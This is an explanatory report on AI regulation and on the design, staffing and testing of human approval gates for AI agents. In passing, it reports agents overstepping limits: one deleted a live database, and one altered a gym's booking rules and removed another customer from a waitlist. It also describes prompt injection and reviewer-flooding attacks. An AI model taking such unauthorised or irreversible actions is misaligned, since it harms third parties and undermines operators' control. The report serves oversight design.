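### Published text in the European Union

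The most detailed definition comes from the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risk. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) has required organisations to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The text doesn't need a label if it has had human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. This rule therefore doesn't require review, because a publisher can add the label instead.

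The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) count a storm warning on a weather service's social media page and a listed company's report to investors as text of public interest. They exclude novels and private business correspondence. The rule would probably not cover an EU electricity supplier's letters to 4,000 customers, since each goes to a named customer, but it might cover a public web page explaining why electricity prices are rising.

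Human review means that someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement deliberately examines the substance of the text and, at a minimum, checks the facts. Editorial control means that an editor has the authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, and uses it. It isn't enough to correct the spelling, have a written policy, use an automated reviewer or approve the text without engaging with it. In one of the Commission's examples of failure, a publisher has a second AI system edit its articles while a human editor checks only the grammar.

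If an AI system makes a substantive change after the sign-off, the exception no longer applies. A newspaper whose software rewrites approved articles for its app would have to review the new version or label it. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, any later change cancels the approval, which is stricter but avoids arguments about which changes are substantive.

The person or company with editorial responsibility must have ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, and the public must be able to find their contact details easily.

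The labelling duty falls on the organisation that decides to use the AI system, and the guidelines exclude organisations that only pass on other people's content. A newspaper that buys a finished supplement, as the Chicago Sun-Times did, might therefore have no duty to label it. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

A voluntary code of practice, published in June 2026, tells organisations how to show that they meet the conditions. Signatories must record the name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility, and describe the staff and procedures they use for review. They don't have to record each review (Freshfields, *EU AI Act Unpacked #33*, 2026). Media companies that already follow professional standards can rely on their existing procedures. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the Commission has formally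 assessed the code as adequate for demonstrating compliance.

The guidelines apply to each text, but the code's paperwork covers only the process. An inspector could learn that a publisher employs a qualified editor without learning whether the editor read a particular article. Documenting only the process is defensible, since logging every review would burden small publishers and could give the authorities a detailed view of a newsroom's work, but it makes the exception easy to abuse.

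An inspector could find the worst cases with a rough calculation. Suppose a news site publishes 200 AI-written summaries a day, each containing eight facts that take a minute apiece to check. Checking them all would take almost 27 hours. A single editor working 8.3 hours would have about 19 seconds per fact. An inspector who knew only the number of summaries and the editor's hours would have good reason to doubt that anyone was checking the facts.

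### New York's FAIR News Act

As first printed in the New York State Senate, the FAIR News Act would have required a human worker to review any news content created wholly or materially by generative AI before it was published. The worker would have needed the authority to "approve, deny, or modify" the system's decisions. Reviewed content would still have needed a label, whereas in the EU a proper review removes the need for one. Lawmakers later dropped the review requirement.

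The bill didn't require the worker to know the subject or check any facts. An employee with the right authority could arguably have complied by glancing at each article.

The original bill would also have required employers of journalists to set up safeguards for confidential sources and material that an AI system could access. Employers could have chosen an access gate, but the bill did not require one.

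New York's FAIR news bill originally required human review, but the first amended version dropped that requirement. The version that passed, the New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025), requires only a label on news content "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created" by generative AI. The attorney general can ask a court to stop violations, with penalties of $1,000 for the first offence and $5,000 for each later one. The Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature* (2026) reports that the bill passed 53 to 7 in the Senate and 130 to 1 in the Assembly.

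Human work could still matter under the final version, because content eligible for copyright registration needs no label. The US Copyright Office requires human authorship, which a person can supply by creatively rewriting or arranging what an AI system produced. The EU exception covers different work. An editor who checks every figure in an AI-written article and finds nothing to change has added no authorship, so the article needs a label in New York but not in the EU. If the editor instead rewrote the article creatively without checking it, it could need a label in the EU but not in New York.

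New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, has until 31 December 2026 to sign or veto the FAIR News Act, according to Ethics and Journalism's *New York's FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026). Jon Schleuss, who leads the NewsGuild union, supports the bill because newsrooms can currently change or ignore their AI guidelines at will. Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press objects that it would force news organisations to carry the government's preferred message. Hilke Schellmann, who teaches journalism at New York University, thinks nobody can tell how much AI help counts as "substantial".

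New York Governor Hochul acted on 61 bills on 23 November (Clark, 2026, *Full list*). She considered one of them, which would have required AI accuracy warnings, too broad and possibly unconstitutional, and vetoed it (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). Neither report mentions a decision on the FAIR News Act, so it was probably still pending in early December. The Act is narrower than the vetoed bill, but it regulates editorial content, which US courts protect more strongly than commercial speech.

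### Decisions about people

Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Under a 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, the high-risk rules won't apply until 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to Data Protection Report (2026).

*Article 14*, as worded on the European Commission's page, mainly covers design. Developers must build a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

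An organisation could meet most of these requirements without an approval gate, for example by having someone monitor the system and stop it if necessary. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list of wanted people. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule, if they consider it disproportionate, for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which are some of the most likely uses of such systems.

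Requiring the two people to check separately should make it harder for one to rely on the other's judgment. But both may look at the same blurred photograph, so they will probably make some of the same mistakes, and the second check would then add less protection than lawmakers seem to have assumed.

The duty concerning automation bias has the least evidence behind it, because Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions don't prevent the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) that the law concentrates on developers and so neglects the design and working conditions that cause the bias. They also expect the duty to be hard to enforce, because it is often impossible to say what an unbiased reviewer would have decided. Their objection about working conditions seems right. A developer can warn reviewers about automation bias, but the reviewers'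 employer decides whether they get 30 seconds or five minutes per request.

#### When a human really decides

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The rule would apply if the electricity supplier's agent cut off a household for non-payment, but not if it sent a routine letter about a tariff.

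Exceptions apply to decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can contest the result and demand that a human step in. That human may get involved only after the decision has taken effect, which makes them a second-degree overseer in Laux's terms.

Under guidelines the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee confirm every decision as a token gesture. The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

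In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In that case, a bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and the bank had made the decision. But the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases. The Court also worried that people would be left unprotected if SCHUFA's argument were accepted, because the bank could not explain the score and the agency would have no duty to.

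A company can't escape Article 22 of the GDPR just by placing an employee at the end of an automated process. It is less clear how a company could prove that its employees do more than follow the automated score, since how often they agree with it can't settle the question. Better evidence would be which other documents employees consulted and why they departed from the score when they did.

In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the drivers' cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown their involvement to be much more than symbolic.

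### Permission to read protected records

The main data protection laws usually require someone to authorise an AI system, a purpose or a project. The system can then read many records, and the laws don't require a person to approve each one.

The security rules under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, restrict electronic health records to people "or software programs" with access rights. A hospital can therefore give an AI agent those rights once, without approving each later use. HIPAA comes closer to requiring case-by-case approval when information leaves the hospital. The hospital can use standing procedures for routine disclosures, but must review most others individually to limit them to what is necessary. This limit doesn't apply when the hospital shares records with another provider for treatment.

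The EU's Digital Omnibus now lets developers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias in AI systems, but only where other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. Only authorised people may have access, under strict controls, and the developer must document that access and record why using the data was strictly necessary. This gives inspectors concrete records to read, which they do not have under the code of practice for published text.

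Another EU law, the European Health Data Space, will require a permit from a public body before anyone reuses health records for purposes such as research or training AI. Most of these rules apply from March 2029. The permit covers a project, and the work takes place in a secure computing environment.

Approving an agent's data access once for a whole project makes more sense than approving every record it reads. A hospital agent that asked a nurse to approve each of 3,000 records would soon cause approval fatigue. A manager who decides once which columns the agent may see can give the request proper attention, and the GDPR limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose. But approving access doesn't prevent later misuse, so an organisation still needs to check what leaves the system.

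### Court filings

Lawyers had a duty to check their filings long before AI. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal court promises that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports the legal claims. A lawyer who signs without reading the cited cases breaks this promise, whether the cases came from a colleague or a chatbot.

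The American Bar Association applied these duties to generative AI in a 2024 ethics opinion, which says the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. That is sensible because legal work ranges from summarising emails to writing Supreme Court briefs, but it gives lawyers little guidance on how much checking is enough. In England, the High Court told lawyers in 2025 that anyone who uses AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources.

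Some judges wanted a specific requirement on top of lawyers' general duties. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that no generative AI had drafted any part of a filing or that a human had checked the AI-drafted language against print reporters or traditional legal databases. The federal appeals court that covers Texas proposed a similar certificate but dropped it in 2024. Critics argued that the certificate duplicated existing duties and that a lawyer who signs a brief without reading it could sign a certificate the same way. It might still help someone who doesn't know that chatbots invent cases.

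Compliance with court rules is easier to check than compliance with most of the other standards, because anyone can look up a cited case. The opposing side has a reason to do so, and a judge who finds that a case was made up has proof that the review failed.

Cases that an AI tool leaves out are much harder to police. The bar association's model rules forbid a lawyer to conceal a controlling decision that the lawyer knows to be directly against the client. If the tool never mentions the decision, the lawyer may not know of it and so doesn't break this rule. The lawyer's research may still have been incompetent, but someone would have to repeat it to prove this, which is the same difficulty that Williams describes for any reviewer.

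### What an inspector could check

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of inspecting oversight under Article 14. An inspector could use a checklist, with items such as whether reviewers have been trained and whether there is a stop button. This takes few resources, but an organisation could tick every box and still have reviewers who miss most errors. Alternatively, researchers could watch reviewers at work and measure how many bad outputs they catch. This tests whether the oversight works, but it takes far more resources, and the result may not apply to another workplace or even to the same system after an update.

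One proposal is to use a checklist first and test people only when the answers are unclear. But an ineffective approval step can still produce clear answers. Anthropic's testers had a working "no" button and the authority to press it, so their approval step would have passed that part of the checklist.

The table compares what an inspector could establish from documents with what would need closer investigation. The last column is a judgement based on the experiments and arithmetic in earlier sections.

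| Rule | Easy to check | Hard to check | Can a reviewer comply at high volume? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, published text | Who is responsible, who reviews and for how many hours | Whether anyone checked the facts in a particular text | Only if the number of reviewers grows with the output |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Training, controls and logs | Whether reviewers resist automation bias | Unlikely if each output needs careful thought |
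| GDPR, Article 22 | The reviewer's authority and how often decisions change | Whether the reviewer considered the case independently | Unlikely with only seconds per case |
| Court filings | Whether cited cases exist | Whether important cases are missing | Yes for citations, if lawyers limit what they sign |
| FAIR News Act as introduced | Whether a worker with authority approved the content | Whether the worker read it | Yes, because a glance might have been enough |

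The original FAIR News Act would have been among the easiest rules to comply with and enforce, but it required so little that readers could have learned almost nothing about an article's accuracy from a publisher's compliance. The EU's standard for published text is much closer to what a good editor does. A publisher can meet it for ten articles a day, but for thousands, it will usually be cheaper to label them as AI-generated. That option may be the best feature of Article 50(4), since a publisher with no time to review articles can label them instead of pretending to have reviewed them.

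Article 14 offers no such alternative. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, an organisation could justify almost any arrangement afterwards as the best available. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) tries to make the article testable by matching it to specific checks, such as whether the system records its actions and decisions. A log of actions helps reconstruct an accident, but it doesn't show whether the person who approved the actions understood them. A regulator could learn more by asking what share of deliberately planted errors reviewers catch, but none of these rules requires that figure.

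### Who takes the blame

When a rule requires a particular person to review an automated system's work, that person can be blamed if the system fails. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system takes the blame for failures they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France Flight 447, where public accounts focused more on the operators' errors than on the systems that had confused them.

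Blame can fall on one person, as it did after the first death of a pedestrian struck by a self-driving test car. In 2018 an Uber car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Vasquez had been looking at a phone, so the blame had some basis. But federal investigators also criticised Uber for doing too little to counter the complacency that monitoring a self-driving car predictably causes.

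An employee who approves 1,000 agent requests a day is in a similar position. If one of those requests leaks a customer's records, the company can produce a log showing that the employee approved it, but the log won't show that the company allowed 30 seconds for the decision.

The argument for naming a responsible person is that people who are harmed need somebody who can explain the decision and correct it. Without one, a customer whose electricity was cut off by mistake may be sent back and forth between the supplier, the software company and the model's developer, as the SCHUFA applicant might have been between the bank and the credit agency. Responsibility can also help reviewers resist pressure, since an editor who must answer for an article has a good reason to refuse to rush it.

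Both arguments can be right, because the person a customer contacts doesn't have to be the one who pays. The Commission's guidelines let a publishing company hold editorial responsibility. Under the GDPR, people can claim compensation from the organisation that controls their data. Rule 11 requires an individual to sign, but it normally makes the law firm jointly responsible too, as in Mata v. Avianca.

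Blaming the reviewer is fairest when they could have done the job properly and chose not to. A lawyer can usually decide how many briefs to sign, and can look up a case before signing. The electricity supplier's employee doesn't set the number of requests or choose what the screen displays. If that employee misses a harmful request, most of the responsibility belongs to whoever decided that 30 seconds was enough time to review it.

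## How organisations design, staff and test approval gates

Before a manager gives a reviewer 30 seconds per request, the manager has already decided what the agent can access and which of its actions need human approval. Those decisions matter as much as the review time. Organisations do best to start with the agent's access, because each request they make unnecessary leaves reviewers more time for the others.

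### Reducing what needs approval

In the opening example, the data manager let the electricity supplier's agent read the names, addresses and tariffs of 4,000 customers. The agent would need only each customer's reference number and tariff if it left blanks in the letter for an ordinary mail-merge program to fill in with names and addresses. A prompt injection typed into a customer's postal address then couldn't reach the agent. A small drawback would be that the agent could no longer notice when an address looks incomplete.

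Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company, uses this approach for its own payroll. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes how salaries and bank details stay inside a sealed part of the hardware while the agent sees only reference codes. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital authorisation that lists the records the agent may use, the expense limits and the maximum total for the bank transfer. The hardware blocks anything outside those limits. The description comes from the company itself. A prompt injection that fools the agent doesn't raise the cap on the total, though the cap wouldn't by itself stop a payment to the wrong account.

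IMDA prefers software-enforced limits like these to instructions in the agent's prompt. A test by Google and three Singapore government agencies illustrates why. An agent helping citizens apply for social assistance often included personal details that the application didn't need. In its reasoning, it sometimes assumed it had to include everything it had received. A reviewer could delete those details from each form, but withholding them from the agent is easier.

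Separate test systems, such as those Replit introduced after its agent deleted a live database, keep many mistakes away from real records. Backups make some losses temporary, but they can't undo a leak. If the supplier copies its customer table every midnight and an agent deletes the table at noon, the supplier loses only half a day's changes. This works only if the agent can't reach the backups and someone has recently tried restoring one.

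Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises blocking connections out of the company's network by default and allowing only the necessary ones. Where a fixed list of allowed connections is too inflexible, a proxy (a program that relays the agent's traffic) can hold unusual connections until a person approves them. A proxy can also add the login to a request so that the agent never sees it.

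Engineers have to build and maintain all this, and limits that are too tight stop useful work. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* describes the central difficulty as finding the tightest sandbox in which the agent can still do its job.

### Sorting by reversibility and impact

Organisations can sort the remaining actions into those the agent takes freely, those it takes and records for a later audit, those it takes only after a person approves, and those it can't take at all.

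Dayos, a Singapore company that automates office software, assessed each type of IT help desk ticket before it let an agent handle them. According to IMDA, it scored them on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent now resolves about 60% of tickets itself, including password resets, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent proposes a repair and a qualified engineer must approve it. The agent doesn't handle the last 10%, which include security changes and live deployments.

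Dayos classes password resets as fully reversible, and only the person who requests one confirms it. If that person is an attacker, the help desk can reset the password again but can't take back whatever the attacker copied. An audit two weeks later would be too late to prevent this. Whoever sorts actions by reversibility has to consider whether anyone can undo the consequences, which may not be clear from an action's name.

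An AI agent can also cause harm in a task that sounds harmless, such as booking a gym class. In August 2026, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It had also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo this. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber security agency, responded the next day. ASD (2026) recommends that a person review and approve an agent's actions, particularly where they may involve third-party services or other users.

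Organisations also need a way to enforce the sorting. Operator, a browser agent that OpenAI launched in January 2025 and later folded into ChatGPT, asked its user to confirm before it placed an order or sent an email. On sensitive sites such as webmail, it paused if the user stopped watching. It refused some tasks, including bank transfers. But the model itself had to recognise when a click would place an order. In OpenAI's pre-launch tests, it asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have.

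In Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents, the developer chooses which functions, such as booking leave, need confirmation. Whenever the agent tries to use one of these functions, the service stops and passes the details to the application, which asks the user to confirm or refuse, so the check doesn't depend on the model requesting it. This works because booking leave is a separate function. In a browser, the same kind of click can open a menu or buy a car, so a developer can't mark the dangerous clicks in advance.

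Companies that use Claude Code's auto mode also keep some decisions for people. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's own site, describes three of them:

- Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, forbid the most dangerous commands in their settings. One of them uses auto mode for all his coding, but approves each comment by hand when the agent reviews a colleague's code.
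- The platform engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has stopped auto mode from approving emails and chat messages.
- A cloud engineer at Gusto, a business software company, checks every action by hand when working on live infrastructure.

All three engineers require human approval for actions that affect either other people or live systems, which is sensible. The article is weaker evidence that the arrangement is safe, because Anthropic published it to promote the product and it gives no accident rates. Gusto's team found a blocked action in roughly 10% of session records. Vorwerck takes this as a sign that the automated reviewer is useful, but some of those blocks may have stopped sound actions.

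### Approving a plan or approving each step

If a reviewer at the electricity supplier spent 30 seconds approving each of the 4,000 letters, the job would take 33 hours. Approving a plan for the whole mailing might take ten minutes.

A plan is useful for settling purpose and scope, such as which customers will get a letter and when. IMDA suggests letting reviewers edit a complex plan instead of only accepting or refusing it. Plans reduced the number of problematic actions in Chen and colleagues' experiment. But a plan offers little protection against a prompt injection that the agent encounters later, and it doesn't restrain the agent unless another program enforces it.

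Terminal 3's monthly authorisation combines the two approaches. A person approves the job once, and the hardware enforces the agent's limits. An organisation without special hardware can do much the same by turning the approved plan into access rules. It then needs a person's approval only for actions that are outside the plan or irreversible. Writing those rules takes effort, so this suits jobs that recur every month better than one-off requests.

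Newsrooms face the same choice. Under the Guardian's 2023 principles, a piece may include significant AI-generated elements only with clear evidence of a specific benefit, human oversight and a senior editor's explicit permission. That permission covers the decision to use AI, but somebody still has to check the text. The Associated Press's 2023 guidance is more useful for that check, because under it staff should treat anything a generative AI tool produces as unvetted source material, which reporters already know how to handle.

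### Making approval informed and binding

IMDA advises keeping approval requests short and avoiding long logs or raw data. But Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did worst when they saw only a short description, so a short request helps only if it keeps the facts that matter. IMDA also suggests showing a confidence score, though earlier research gives little reason to expect this to improve decisions.

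For the tariff letters, the screen should show the employee's original instruction, the letter with changes from the template marked, and the source of the rates. It should also show the number of recipients, anyone on the list who isn't an affected customer, and the combined effect, which is that 4,000 households will learn that their price changes in March.

A plain-language explanation can help reviewers, but it can also steer their attention. IMDA gives an example from CodeBuddy, a coding agent made by the Chinese technology company Tencent. The agent proposes a command that copies a whole database into a compressed backup file. CodeBuddy's explanation mentions the new file, but ends by calling the command "a read-only operation". That's true of the original database, but a reviewer responsible for customer data should worry more about the second copy.

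Approval also has to cover the action that is actually carried out. Bindschaedler and colleagues' rule that any change cancels the approval works well for a single document, but a mailing list changes constantly. If the reviewer approves the letters on Monday and they go out on Thursday, a few of the 4,000 customers will probably have moved or left by then, so a strict rule would send the batch back for approval every time. The supplier could let the program remove people from the list without a new approval but never add anyone. A change to a rate, a date or the wording would still cancel the approval.

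IMDA also recommends that permissions expire after a set time or session. But in its own example, Tencent's CodeBuddy, permission to edit files ends with the session, while permission to run a typed command lasts permanently for that project or command. This seems the wrong way round, since a typed command can do everything an edit can and much more. CodeBuddy partly makes up for this by asking again when an approved command looks suspicious, for instance when the agent has attached a second command to it.

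ASD's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends "just-in-time" logins for high-impact actions. The system issues each login when the agent needs it and withdraws it afterwards. For the letters, the agent's access to tariff records could end when the batch goes out. Very short permissions add to approval fatigue, because each one that expires during a job causes another request.

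### Staffing the gate

A reviewer has to know enough to disagree with the agent. IMDA warns that people who use agents to write software from plain-language descriptions may lack the engineering knowledge to judge the code. At PwC Singapore, a professional services firm, subject specialists review the report sections that agents draft, and a separate team maintains the agents. X0PA, a recruitment software company, trains its users to watch for specific agent weaknesses, such as misreading an unusual career path. Such specific training seems more promising than general warnings about automation bias, although IMDA reports no test of whether it works.

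Reviewers also need to be able to refuse without being penalised. In advice reprinted by New Business, the National Cyber Security Centre says the people responsible for an agent should be "empowered and incentivised to intervene". Incentives are harder to get right, because a reviewer who stops a doubtful batch looks unproductive if the supplier measures letters approved per hour. The supplier could count careful refusals as completed work, and let only a more senior person overrule a refusal, with a written reason.

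The person who wants an action shouldn't always be the one who approves it. The confirmation in Amazon's service is useful because a user can tell whether an agent has misunderstood them, but it won't stop an employee who wants to export the customer table and sell it. A request to export the table should go to the data manager, however senior the employee is.

The catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards agency, includes dual authorisation for the most serious actions. The system carries out a chosen command only after two authorised people approve it. Deleting the supplier's customer table would be one such command. NIST suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder, and tells organisations to consider the risk of delay where public safety may require an immediate response. Where possible, the two approvers should examine different evidence so that they don't both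 miss the same thing.

#### Workload and delay

An employee who reads 100 requests a day for five minutes each has no slack, and delays grow quickly as slack disappears. In a standard queueing model, where requests arrive at random and some take longer than others, the average wait is

W = m·u/(1−u)

where m is the average review time and u is the share of the day the reviewer is busy. A reviewer who is busy half the time keeps a request waiting five minutes on average. At 90%, the wait is 45 minutes, and at 100% the queue grows without limit.

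If two people shared the 100 requests, each would be busy for half the day, and the average wait would fall below two minutes. The second person would cost another £300 a day. The two reviewers could spend some of their spare time auditing automatic actions, or writing letters by hand to maintain the knowledge they need for reviewing.

Turner reports that the National Cyber Security Centre suggests running experiments with agents during office hours at first, when more people are available to watch. By contrast, an engineer at Nuro started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three pull requests waiting in the morning. This can be reasonable even with nobody awake to supervise, because a pull request is only a proposal until someone accepts it. An agent that could change the live system overnight would need a different arrangement.

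### Testing whether reviewers catch anything

IMDA suggests auditing reviewers by how often they reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate may indicate that a reviewer is approving requests without checking them, and fast responses may indicate fatigue. Both measures are easy to collect, but a manager can't interpret either without knowing how many harmful requests the reviewer catches.

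IMDA also recommends looking for "outlier" reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'. This could backfire if the other reviewers approve requests by reflex, because the outlier may be the only one reading them.

Organisations can measure how often reviewers catch errors by planting known errors among the real requests. Airports have done this for years, using software that inserts images of fictional weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags and records whether the screener notices. The supplier could plant one harmful request a day among the 100 its employee reads, such as a letter with last year's rate or a file addressed to a former contractor. Some planted errors should be omissions, and some should be detectable only by connecting the request with earlier steps. Otherwise the test measures only how well reviewers catch easy mistakes. The software must block a planted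 request even if the reviewer approves it.

With one planted error a day, it takes months to estimate a detection rate precisely. If the employee catches 16 of 20 in the first month, the estimated rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 58% and 92%. After five months, catching 80 of 100 would narrow the range to between 71% and 87%. A month's figures are therefore enough to show that a gate catches almost nothing, but far too uncertain to rank two employees against each other. Using them to discipline employees would also encourage employees to warn one another about the tests.

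Planting errors changes the reviewer performance it is meant to measure. If a real attempt to export the customer table happens once a year and a planted one happens every month, reviewers see far more planted attempts than real ones. The prevalence effect suggests that they will become better at noticing both. This benefit may last only as long as the planting continues, and the extra alertness may lead reviewers to refuse more legitimate requests. The supplier should therefore have an experienced colleague reassess a sample of refused requests to measure the false rejection rate.

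Organisations need to test the gate's software as well as its reviewers. IMDA describes how Knovel Engineering, a consultancy, tested an agent belonging to the Singapore property company City Developments Limited. The testers logged in to accounts with limited access and asked indirect questions about other parts of the business. For example, someone with access only to property data might ask about a hotel's revenue. They compared the answers with those given to authorised accounts to see whether anything had leaked. ASD also advises testing whether an agent can get around human approval.

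An organisation can use the results to decide when to give an agent more freedom. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, first gave coding agents only to its own staff. It limited the agents to lower-risk systems and didn't let them connect to outside tools through MCP, a common protocol. This slows adoption, but a mistake in the first few months affects fewer people.

### Where official guidance conflicts

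Official guidance agrees on least privilege and on human approval for the most serious actions, but differs on which work agents should do at all. ASD (2026), summarising the five countries' guidance, tells organisations to limit agents to low-risk tasks. Singapore's framework includes agents that run a payroll, rank job applicants and draft reports on where a bank customer's wealth came from, with people making or checking the important decisions. ASD's position also seems to vary. The full guidance explains how to approve high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if agents never took any. In July, ASD (2026) advised starting with lower-risk uses before expanding what agents may do, which is easier to reconcile with Singapore's approach.

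Sources also disagree about who should approve an action. Under ASD's guidance, several agents can approve a moderate-stakes action if they agree, while a high-stakes action also needs a human. NIST's dual authorisation requires two people. Agents built on the same model may miss the same problems, so their agreement is a poor substitute for a second person when the action is irreversible. Using two people costs more and takes longer, which is a good reason to reserve dual authorisation for very few actions.

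ASD would also put a human checkpoint before actions where an error would have serious consequences, such as "network egress" (any traffic that leaves the organisation's network). Taken literally, that could require approval for every web page an agent opens. The National Cyber Security Centre's approach of using a list of permitted connections and asking a person only about exceptions is much more practical.

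OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security advice, recommends human approval for high-impact actions but also treats overwhelming the human reviewer as a threat. An attacker who can make an agent send hundreds of requests may get a harmful one approved because the reviewer is exhausted. Capping the number of requests each agent can send would help. OWASP also advises that the system receiving a request, rather than a language model, should check whether the agent is allowed to make it. Auto mode relies on a model for that decision, so a company following OWASP's advice would still need fixed access controls as well.

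NIST hasn't yet settled its advice on agents. It is adapting its security catalogue to AI systems in a project it recently renamed Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems, and the planned versions include one for systems of several agents. Formal guidance will replace the National Cyber Security Centre's August advice, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

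Finance has more specific proposals. Fintech News Singapore describes SAFR, a framework from Singapore's central bank that would check an agent's identity, its authority and the institution's risk limits before a payment or trade goes through. PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* reports that EU financial supervisors have so far called only for "enhanced governance" of the most advanced models. Banks also lack a common standard for what an agent's record should contain, according to The Asian Banker's *How much authority should banks give AI agents*.

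Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list human oversight and least privilege among ten principles for managing agents, but note that the maturity of the supporting practices and evidence varies considerably across the ten. Where guidance conflicts, an organisation has good reason to choose the rule it can test.

### The tariff letters, action by action

The electricity supplier can now design the gates for its customer notices. In this version, the agent never sees names, addresses or bank details.

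| Agent's action | Gate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Draft the letter from company templates | None | The draft stays in the workspace and anyone can discard it |
| Read the published price list | None, but the system logs it | The information is public, and the log shows which version the agent used |
| Read reference numbers and tariffs for the 4,000 affected customers | The data manager approves once, and access ends with the job | The agent needs this data, but only for this mailing |
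| Read names, addresses or bank details | Forbidden | The mail-merge program adds names and addresses, and nobody needs bank details |
| Change a customer's record | Forbidden, through read-only access | Writing a letter doesn't require it |
| Send a sample to the customer-service team | None, but the system logs it | Only employees receive it |
| Send the letters to customers | A customer-service reviewer and someone from the pricing team both approve | Nobody can unsend them, and a wrong price affects thousands of people |
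| Add a recipient or change the letter after approval | The system cancels the approval | The approvers agreed to a particular letter and list |
| Send anything to an address outside the customer list | Forbidden, through the mailing program | The job never requires it, and a prompt injection might |

The agent could take a forbidden action only by defeating the access controls, so reviewers spend no time on these rows during the job. An engineer has to set up the controls, but the supplier can reuse them for the next mailing.

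The data manager might spend ten minutes on the access request. The customer-service reviewer could spend an hour reading 30 finished letters, and the person from pricing could spend 20 minutes checking the rates. At £36 an hour, these checks would cost £54, compared with £1,200 for a 30-second look at every letter. The mailing may still wait a day for the second approver, so the supplier has to start early enough to give customers proper notice.

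Reading 30 of the 4,000 letters will usually reveal a common mistake but not a rare one. If one letter in ten has the wrong rate, the sample has a 96% chance of including one. If only four letters are wrong, the chance is about 3%. A simple program should therefore compare every rate with the price list before the reviewer sees the letters. If the price list is wrong, the program will pass all 4,000 letters, so the person from pricing should check the list against the company's original decision on the new tariff.
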